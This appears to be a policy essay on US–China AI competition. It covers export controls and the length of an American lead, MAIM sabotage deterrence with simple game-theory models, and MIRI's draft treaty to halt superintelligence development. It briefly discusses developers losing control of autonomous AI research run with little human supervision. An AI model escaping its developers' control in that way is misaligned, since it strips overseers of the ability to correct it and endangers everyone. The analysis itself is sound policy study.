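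A gap of a few percent on a test may hide a large difference on harder work. The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading models did in about half. These were preliminary tests of one skill, but they make it hard to believe that Kimi K3 erased the lead.

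So the gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips, partly because Chinese developers don't rely only on Huawei's chips. They also use American chips, some smuggled and some in foreign data centers. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the policy analyst Chris McGuire cited a White House statement that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

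Distillation is another reason. A developer sends a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than discovering everything on its own. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. McGuire cautions that distillation reproduces only part of the training process, so the developer still needs compute for the rest.

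A developer also doesn't need the most compute to make a good model. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its estimate for Grok 4, from the American developer xAI, is about 5 × 10²⁶, over a hundred times as much, though it calls that figure speculative. Grok 4 came out four months earlier and scored 147 on the index, while Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145, and the margins of error overlap. Even if the Grok 4 estimate is several times too high, xAI used far more compute for a similar score.

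Finally, at any given moment, many of a country's AI chips are running finished models for customers, and only a minority are training its best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the use of chips to run models as the main reason to care about total compute. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many copies. The United States could therefore have much more AI labor available than China even if its models were only slightly more capable.

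Anthropic sees the closeness of the models as a reason to tighten controls, because it believes foreign compute and distillation keep China near the frontier. A skeptic would reply that four years of controls haven't produced a large lead in models, and that there is always another loophole. The next couple of years should help settle this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all access to overseas compute.

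If that happened to every Chinese developer and each release still brought the same improvement, China would progress at half its old speed and fall another six months behind every year. The lead would take nearly two years to grow from seven months to eighteen, which it would reach around the end of 2028. An eighteen-month lead is within Anthropic's range, but reaching it by then would require almost perfect enforcement from the start.

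### What eighteen months would buy

A country with an eighteen-month lead can pause for safety research for a total of eighteen months before the lead is gone. If American developers stop for six months to study a worrying model, they have twelve months left, and after two more pauses of the same length they have none.

Going slowly instead of stopping doesn't help, as some simple arithmetic shows. Let L be the lead in months, *s* the leader's speed and *r* the rival's, with 1 as the normal speed of progress at the frontier. As long as the rival is faster, the lead lasts L/(*r* − *s*) months. For a lead of eighteen months:

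| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | How long the lead lasts | Delay gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Normal | 18 months | 18 months |
| Half | Normal | 36 months | 18 months |
| Stopped | Half | 36 months | 36 months |
| Half | Half | Indefinitely | Grows as long as both stay slow |

The leader gets the same eighteen months of delay whether it stops or goes at half speed. It can get more only by slowing the rival down. This is a good argument for chip controls if the aim is to gain time, and an even better one for an agreement, because the extra time is open-ended only if both sides slow down. The table also assumes that nobody steals the leader's models, but a thief who copied the weights could erase most of the lead in an afternoon.

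Whether an eighteen-month lead is enough depends on how hard one thinks alignment is. Aschenbrenner's essays treated a two-year lead as a comfortable margin, so eighteen months would have been close to what he wanted. It would also be enough if safety requires only several months of extra testing before each of the next few major models. But Barnett and Scher think alignment may take decades. If it takes twenty years, an eighteen-month lead covers less than a tenth of that time, and the leader would still need another way to stop everyone for the rest. A lasting lead is therefore a reasonable safety plan only for people already fairly optimistic about alignment.

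Advocates also tend to overlook that even when a country has a lead, the decision to slow down is made by companies that are racing one another. In late 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a top model within about four weeks, and Epoch AI scored them at 154, 150 and 152. If any one of them had paused for six months, it would have lost its place to the others, however far behind China was. The government would have to make them all pause together.

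A national project could do that, which is probably the best thing about it. It could also protect the models better than a company can. But its officials would have justified the project as a way to beat China, and they would be under great pressure not to waste the advantage by standing still.

### What if the rival won't accept it?

A country that expects to lose permanently may decide to act while it still can. It could sabotage the leader's data centers or threaten Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips the lead depends on. Export controls make the second threat somewhat worse, because a country that can't buy those chips loses less if the factories stop.

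Anthropic replies that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression, and that a close race is more dangerous because it pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety. Both points may be right once the lead exists, but the danger is greatest earlier, while the lead is growing and the rival can still try to stop it. How frightened the rival is depends on what it expects the leader to do, and Chhabra's phrase "American dominance" would not reassure Beijing. A government that wants to set terms therefore has good reason to announce tolerable ones early.

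Even a country with a lead may not be able to negotiate good terms. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it could not persuade the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy.

### Who would hold the power?

Anthropic says that responsibility for the most capable AI should rest with democratically elected governments. It makes a strong argument against letting an authoritarian state lead. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse, but powerful AI could do the work without them.

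The same argument applies to the United States. An American president with the same systems would also need fewer willing soldiers and police, and so would have less to fear from their refusal. Anthropic relies on American institutions to prevent abuse, yet its favorable scenario would test them severely, because the few laboratories at the frontier would all be in one country. A national project would concentrate power further by bringing those laboratories under one executive. The reply that the Chinese Communist Party would be worse is a convincing reason to prefer an American leader, but it doesn't show that either would give the power back.

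An alliance should be somewhat safer than a national project, because its members could restrain one another. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines and Taiwan has TSMC's factories, so the United States can't easily ignore them. Their leverage is weaker if all the best models are American. An ally that withheld its machines would disrupt production of the next generation of chips, but the United States could cut off that ally's access to AI immediately. Allies that want a real say would need to secure it in advance, perhaps through shared control of the models.

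### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have to buy Chinese ones, and their money helps Chinese manufacturers improve. There are signs that companies are turning to Chinese chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned cluster that would provide roughly as much compute as Horinger does now. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays one unnamed person's report that the developer Z.ai has finished a much larger site and switched on part of it.

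The Z.ai site is less alarming than it sounds, because much of it may stay empty for some time. If its chips were as efficient as Horinger's, filling the full gigawatt would take nearly 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

Defenders of the controls also point out that Beijing was spending heavily on its own chips years before 2022 and would have continued anyway. Huawei is held back by supply rather than demand. It is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and its manufacturing partner can't get the machines needed to print the finest circuits. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers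 will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, because the programming tools for Chinese chips are unreliable and poorly documented.

Selling China more chips would have a much larger and quicker effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips sold in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

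The objection therefore seems wrong about this decade but may be right about the next. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Huawei plans to start stacking the processing layers of its AI chips in 2030, which could partly make up for its coarser circuits. That timetable is tolerable for a government that means to use its lead soon, either to negotiate or to allow a few years of caution, but it is a much bigger problem for one that hopes to stay ahead forever.

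## Could rival powers keep each other in check by threat?

Anyone who plans for a lasting lead has to worry that the countries falling behind will sabotage the leader. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a policy that would use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. If the major powers can wreck one another's AI projects, and each has good reason to do so, then perhaps none of them will try to build superintelligence alone.

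Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

### Why a state would attack a rival's AI project

Suppose one country is racing to build superintelligence. It might lose control of the system, which would then threaten everybody. Or it might keep control and use the system to invent weapons that no other country could resist, perhaps even a way around nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that either outcome would put its rivals' survival at risk, so they expect the rivals to disable the project instead of waiting to see how it turns out.

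Both dangers are greatest during an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) define in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* as fully autonomous AI research. It is the extreme form of recursive self-improvement. A country that starts a recursion a few months ahead might finish too far ahead for its rivals to catch up. The developer would also be more likely to lose control, because very few humans would be supervising the work.

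Rivals would probably respond first by spying, then by covertly disrupting training runs, then by launching open cyberattacks, and only later by physically attacking data centers. Starting with milder actions gives the other country a chance to stop and shows it that the attacker is willing to go further.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence) separates the argument into a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that sabotage, or the fear of it, will keep any country from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that governments should want this standoff and try to make it safer. Someone can accept the prediction and still be horrified by the standoff.

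To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell one another what would provoke an attack. They say companies should build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and that governments should not fortify them so heavily that milder sabotage stops working. Inspectors, eventually with help from AI, could learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only runs chatbots.

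### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence is one part of what Hendrycks and colleagues call the "Multipolar Strategy". Another part, nonproliferation, deals with terrorists, who have no data centers to threaten and so can't be deterred that way. Governments would keep track of AI chips, protect the weights of dangerous models, and make sure developers build in safeguards against misuse. The United States and China could both support this, since neither wants terrorists to have biological weapons.

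Competitiveness means staying strong enough that a rival can't dictate terms. For the United States, this includes making more of its advanced chips at home, in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply, and using AI well in the armed forces. People who want a lasting lead favor many of the same measures, but here the purpose is to avoid falling badly behind.

Some of the policies grouped under this name work against each other. Good security keeps thieves away from model weights, but it also keeps out the foreign spies that rivals need to observe each other. Delaney notes that, for this reason, someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the very highest level of cybersecurity. Domestic chip factories create a similar problem. Hendrycks and Khoja list fragile supply chains among the weaknesses that make sabotage possible, and a country that makes its own chips has a less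 fragile supply chain.

### What the standoff is supposed to lead to

If MAIM worked, at least two powers would have advanced AI and none would have superintelligence. This multipolar balance would hold because everyone's data centers would be vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the standoff will lead to a détente, after which the powers could go through a recursion slowly and under multilateral supervision. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise say that MAIM should hold "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify.

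MAIM is a transitional arrangement, intended to lead to something closer to joint development under inspection. The threat would probably remain after the transition, because countries that signed an agreement would still need a way to deal with a cheat. Hendrycks and Khoja want the power to disable a rival's project to back up any inspections.

The ability to threaten rivals would also determine who has a say. A country with a weak AI industry but good hackers or missiles, such as Russia, could demand a place in the negotiations. Most countries have neither a strong AI industry nor these means of attack, so they would depend on what the powerful ones agreed.

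### A simple model of the threat

A small calculation shows how much the threat depends on detection. Suppose that a state gains 100 if it races to superintelligence undetected, and loses 50 if a rival catches and sabotages it. Staying out of the race is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival detects the project and stops it, the expected value of racing is

100(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 100 − 150*p*,

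which is positive whenever *p* is below two thirds. The numbers are purely illustrative. For any gain G and loss L, racing pays when *p* is below G/(G + L), so a bigger prize or a milder punishment makes deterrence harder.

A two-in-three chance of successful sabotage can be hard to reach because several things have to go right. The rival's spies have to notice the project, its analysts have to recognize what they are looking at, its leaders have to decide to act, and the attack has to work. If each of these has a 90% chance, independently of the others, all four happen only about 66% of the time. That is just under two in three, so racing is still just barely worthwhile.

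False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a threat deters a state only to the extent that the state can make itself safer by not racing. Suppose the rival has a probability *f* of sabotaging a state that isn't racing. Staying out is then worth −50*f* instead of 0, and racing is the better choice whenever *p* is below (2 + *f*)/3. If *f* is 30%, the rival has to stop 77% of races to deter racing, instead of 67%. If the rival can't tell which states are racing, so that *f* equals *p*, racing is the better choice unless the rival always attacks everybody.

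A nervous government can therefore make things worse by acting on weaker evidence. Suppose it stops 60% of races and attacks 5% of innocent projects. It then lowers its standard of proof, and now stops 75% of races but attacks 30% of innocent projects. The share of races it must stop to deter racing has risen from 68% to 77%, so racing is still worthwhile.

Here is how the threshold moves when one thing changes at a time:

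| Change to the example | Racing pays if the chance that a rival stops it is below |
|---|---|
| None (gain 100, loss 50) | 67% |
| The prize is ten times as large | 95% |
| Sabotage costs the racer only 10 | 91% |
| Rivals attack 30% of innocent projects | 77% |
| Staying out brings shared benefits worth 40 | 40% |

The last row suggests that making restraint attractive may be more effective than improving the threat. If countries that stay out share the benefits of slower development, their rivals can deter them even with much poorer intelligence-gathering. The détente that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for would help in this way, but a standoff that never led to shared benefits would not.

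### Can governments see enough?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could get such reliable information. Chips and data centers are the easiest to watch, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter as much, and neither is visible to satellites. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for considerably less than American frontier models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

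Even what a rival can see is hard to measure. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for Huawei's Horinger site, for example, was nearly four times their lowest. A rival could also misread an accurate count. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and American officials mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence.

Arnold also expects progress to come in sudden spurts and to be spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Spying on all of them would create its own tensions, because the target can't easily tell whether a spy is monitoring its work or stealing it. Those tensions could escalate until each side thinks the other is about to attack and decides to attack first.

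Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that governments would be frightened and badly informed anyway, and that MAIM at least gives them ways to share information and respond in steps. David Abecassis of MIRI had argued that a recursion might take days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they think is long enough.

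Defenders of deterrence are right that poor information is dangerous under any policy, but it is more dangerous when the policy is to act on it. A government that misreads a satellite image does no harm if it does nothing in response. Their reply is more convincing about inspections, which could raise the detection rate and lower the false alarm rate at the same time. But most of the stability would then come from the inspections, which don't exist yet.

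### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three researchers at RAND, responded to the proposal within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They worried that the standoff could become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One is that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

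Hendrycks and Khoja think disruption would be easier than this. They argue that frontier AI needs enormous data centers, which are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, that security at most laboratories is very lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If they are right, an attacker could set a project back without destroying hundreds of sites.

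Leaders would still have to order an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they believe a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

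Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are personal judgments, and the last two assume that the earlier steps have happened, but they make it hard to treat MAIM as the default. A six-month delay is also a modest success for a policy meant to keep the peace for years.

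The threats that would do more lasting damage are harder to believe. Countries already carry out cyberattacks on one another, so a threat of more is credible, but the damage may be temporary. Missiles would do much more lasting damage, but a threat to fire them at a nuclear power's territory is much less credible. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if developers get good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, missiles are the only threat left, and the standoff becomes dangerously unstable.

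Rehman and colleagues also doubted that even a credible threat would deter anyone. A country that gives up its program out of fear loses the program, which is roughly all it would lose in an attack. In the model, L, the racer's extra loss from sabotage, is then zero, so racing is the better choice unless the rival is certain to stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a country that refuses to stop. The country would have to spend heavily to protect its data centers, leaving less for research. It might choose safer methods if its rivals attacked only the riskiest ones. And if it ignored every warning, its intentions would at least be clear. This seems reasonable, but it defends only the weaker claim that MAIM can help by slowing a determined country and clarifying its motives. The standoff would still end in either superintelligence or war.

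### Where would the line be?

For deterrence to work, a state also needs some idea of what it mustn't do. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with no human involvement. Rendall and colleagues note that coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, so a company could approach that point gradually, with no obvious moment of change. Delaney calls this "salami-slicing", in which a country keeps adding chips and enlarging its training runs, but no single step would justify an attack.

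Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem reluctant to test the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could start with vague lines and clarify them through continuing talks, and that if the talks failed, the first small attacks would show a country that it had gone too far.

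The model supports both sides of this argument. Suppose that reaching superintelligence takes ten steps, each with only an 11% chance of provoking an attack that ends the project. The chance of an attack somewhere along the way is 69%, just above the two-thirds threshold, so a state that looks at the whole path is better off not starting, and ambiguity deters it. But if the state takes the first step anyway, perhaps without noticing, the chance of an attack over the remaining nine steps is 65%. Continuing is now the better choice, and it becomes more attractive with each further step.

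A threat that stays equally vague throughout the project is therefore weakest when it matters most. To fix this, rivals have to become more likely to respond as the project advances, which an escalating series of responses should achieve. This works only if both sides roughly agree on how far along the project is. If they don't, one government will consider an attack overdue when the other thinks it is a response to a false alarm.

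Rival powers may also disagree about who started the fight. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this confuses self-defense with aggression, because the country bidding for total dominance is the one being coercive. That may be fair when a country really is making such a bid. But a government whose companies are automating their own research will probably see an attack on those companies as an attack on its economy, and retaliate accordingly.

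### Does the threat settle into a stable balance?

An arrangement is an equilibrium if no country can do better by changing its behavior alone. The most basic objection to MAIM is that it has no stable equilibrium, because the prize for a successful breakout is too big and the punishment too uncertain.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in when a country has to act. Mutual assured destruction rests on a secure second strike, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. A country with that ability can wait when a warning is unclear. Under MAIM, a country has to act before its rival builds superintelligence, because a rival that already has it may be able to block the attack. Mazarr says that in this respect MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful.

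Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it is a flaw. They designed MAIM around preemption and compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. MAIM doesn't require retaliation or even proof of who carried out the sabotage, and it only has to work for some years. All of this is true, but leaders would still be under pressure to act early on doubtful evidence.

A formal version of the objection appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Suppose that a country considers a nuclear first strike with a probability π of wiping out the enemy's arsenal. The prize is V, the damage from retaliation is D, and acting costs I. Striking pays only if

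V > [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

If π is 10%, D is 1,000 and I is negligible, the prize has to exceed 9,000. More destructive weapons raise D and make a strike less attractive. The race to superintelligence is different in this analysis because waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, which a rival may cause anyway. D therefore drops out of the calculation, so even the prospect of a worse disaster would not discourage a country from racing, however large D became.

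This is a good description of a race that nobody can stop. But if sabotage works, waiting is no longer useless, because a country that waits can stop one that races. The result shows where countries would end up if their intelligence or sabotage failed, rather than refuting MAIM.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that restraint can be stable even without sabotage. In their model, two competitors choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a fixed speed. When the leader gets ahead of safety research, both risk disaster, and the risk grows as the gap widens. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, but it stops being one when the risk is high, and the competitors can then pace themselves. At risk levels in between, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so each competitor is better off slowing down if it expects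 the other to, and racing if it doesn't.

Fudenberg and Koh modeled companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. They found that restraint is harder to sustain when competitors can hide new capabilities for a while, because one that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. This is consistent with Arnold's view that observation is important. Their results also suggest that fear of a shared disaster could provide some of the restraint that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from the threat of attack, provided that both governments take the disaster seriously.

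Having several rival powers strengthens deterrence but also raises the risk that an innocent project is attacked. If three rivals each have an independent 40% chance of stopping a race, the chance that at least one of them stops it is 78%, which is enough to deter in the simple model, while a single rival's 40% is not. But if each also has a 10% chance of attacking an innocent project, that project faces a 27% chance of attack. Deterrence still works on these numbers, because 78% is above the 76% threshold, but a world with that many attacks on innocent projects would not be peaceful, so MIRI's rating of "High" for war under this scenario seems about right.

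### Reassurance instead of threats

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) object that this ignores how states could build trust deliberately. They want the United States to consider showing that it wouldn't threaten other countries' survival even if powerful AI allowed it to. A rival that expects to survive losing has less reason to start a war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause, and calls losing but surviving a "safe loss".

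Such promises are hard to believe, partly because a later president could break them. Breaking one might have serious consequences for a country today but trivial ones once it had become overwhelmingly powerful. Even the same leaders may become more aggressive once domination is within reach. Patell and Guest suggest partial remedies, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. They concede that reassurance is very difficult if a rival is certain that America will get a decisive advantage. If the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, which is more realistic, a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent a war.

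Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, keep up their own AI development, and prepare their societies for accidents and misuse. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough would let one country dominate the rest. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for making the AI ecosystem more resilient instead of racing or restricting progress.

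This leads to opposite advice about data centers. Mazarr wants to disperse, conceal and defend them so that nobody gains from striking first, while Hendrycks and colleagues want them to remain visible and vulnerable. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, protecting them makes sense, because a rival will have time to catch up and little reason to attack. But if AI could improve itself to superintelligence within months, protecting them could leave a frightened rival no way to stop the project except with missiles.

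## What would an agreed halt involve, and what would follow it?

Under a halt, governments would agree not to build superintelligence, inspect one another to make sure, and reserve sabotage for countries that cheat or refuse to join. Deterrence leaves every country free to build it and relies on the fear of sabotage to stop them.

The most detailed plan for an agreed halt is a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Scott Alexander introduced on Astral Codex Ten, includes a long shutdown of this kind as "Plan S", one of four alternatives to the project's own Plan A.

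### Two countries in charge

The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would track chips, review training runs and update the detailed rules. In an emergency its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join and suggest amendments, which the council would have to consider but could reject.

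A treaty about AI chips would almost certainly have to include Taiwan, whose status is delicate. Taiwan lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities even though it isn't counted as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues hope it would also accept inspections under an AI treaty.

The main limits apply to the total compute used in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
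|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The authors would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the ceiling low on purpose, partly to leave room for better algorithms.

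### Where a real training run would fall

DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is four times the ceiling, so nobody could train another model with that much compute under the halt. Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is five hundred times the ceiling.

The treaty would not require anyone to delete these models, however. DeepSeek could keep running R1, and anyone with a copy could train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP, or 2.5% of the compute originally used to train it. Existing large models could therefore stay in use, but any new general-purpose model would have to be smaller.

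Suppose a company wanted to train a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth of the compute used for R1. It would have to report the run in advance, let inspectors examine all the code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it saw something worrying.

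Governments would also have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic but optimistic level of efficiency, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. Training another R1 would take them eight years. At the same efficiency, Huawei's Horinger site, which Cottier and Bye put at 81,000 H100-equivalents, could reach the ceiling in about three and a half hours. Inspectors would therefore need to find every large data center but could safely ignore hobbyists.

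Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, with inspectors on site. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even on the proposal's own timetable. Governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but would have two years to register the rest. A government acting in good faith could therefore be in breach of the treaty for most of its first two years, which would be a bad start for an agreement between countries that already suspect each other of cheating.

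### Limits on research

A cap on compute would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, and into ways of training models across scattered sites that inspectors might miss. It also restricts research into more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them.

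Officials would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody could fund, host, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors inside organizations whose projects were hard to tell apart from banned ones. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum.

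### Countries that stay out

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a country that didn't join. They would also need permission to sell it other chips made with 28-nanometer technology or better, which covers far more than AI hardware. Outsiders could still rent monitored computing power from members.

If a country seemed to be working toward superintelligence, members could move from sanctions and visa bans to cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. Force would be a last resort. The attacker would have to explain itself publicly and stop once the danger was gone, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This is close to the threat Hendrycks and colleagues describe, except that a written rule would define what provokes an attack.

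The rule is harsher than it looks, because the draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. If Brazil stayed out and trained a chatbot the size of R1, members could treat this as a bid for superintelligence, even though people all over the world already run models of that size. Members would be expected to try diplomacy first and respond in proportion, but Brazil would have to prove its innocence to a council on which it had no seat.

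### What changed after 2023

Before MIRI's draft, Miotti (2023) proposed the same global limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, with safety rules for models above 10²¹ FLOP. Countries would report their own hardware and meet every year in Geneva to review the limits. They would negotiate later over an agency to enforce them. The treaty would not restrict research or require anyone to move chips into monitored facilities.

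Miotti would also have banned the possession and use of models above the ceiling. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 such models, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Two years after Miotti's proposal, Scher and colleagues concluded that it was no longer feasible to stop people using these models.

The proposals for who would be in charge changed even faster. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared earlier in 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It set the same ceiling but put a council of fifteen in charge. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have had seats, and the rest of the world would have elected the other ten. Most decisions would have needed only a majority. The November draft replaced the council with two governments, each with a veto over any decision, on the grounds that fewer members can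 adapt the rules faster.

That is probably more realistic, since nobody else could stop the United States or China. But it gives most countries very little say over a technology they would be promising not to develop.

The November draft also makes permission harder to get. A company needs those two signatures before a medium-sized run, whereas in the book's version it could normally go ahead if the agency hadn't replied within thirty days.

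### How governments might get there

Scher and colleagues don't expect anyone to sign all this at once. They sketch six stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

In the first of six stages, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would track their own chips. The second stage would add secure lines between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of major training runs. In the third, the two countries would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The treaty would follow in the fourth. The world would then work on making superintelligence safe in the fifth stage and build superintelligence in the sixth.

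The early stages seem worthwhile even if the later ones never happen. Someone who prefers deterrence or a slower race could support advance notice of training runs, because it makes false alarms less likely. The large step is from the third stage to the fourth, when both countries have to stop doing something they believe is making them rich and powerful. Scher and colleagues (2026) still conceded, in the version of their report published in conference proceedings in July, that the political will for this did not exist. MIRI responds in its summary that political will often appears suddenly after being absent, and that a crisis or a near miss could produce it.

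### What the halt is for, and who could end it

The halt is meant to buy time to solve alignment, which could take decades, according to the report. In a talk called *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher complained that a plan to race ahead of China might leave only a couple of months for all the necessary safety work. The report says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but recommends preparing for a long one because leaders could always shorten it. Leaders would probably also want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, even if alignment turned out to be easy.

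None of the fifteen articles sets a test for ending the halt. The treaty has no expiry date, and its members would review it every three years. The accompanying report suggests some conditions:

- alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of solving the problems they take on;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- there are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models;
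- a globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

The United States and China would decide together whether the conditions for ending the halt had been met, so either could prolong it for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, if China expected American companies to pull ahead once the limits were lifted, its officials could keep calling the evidence unconvincing, and nobody could overrule them. The only other way to escape the limits would be to withdraw from the treaty on twelve months' notice, which would wreck it.

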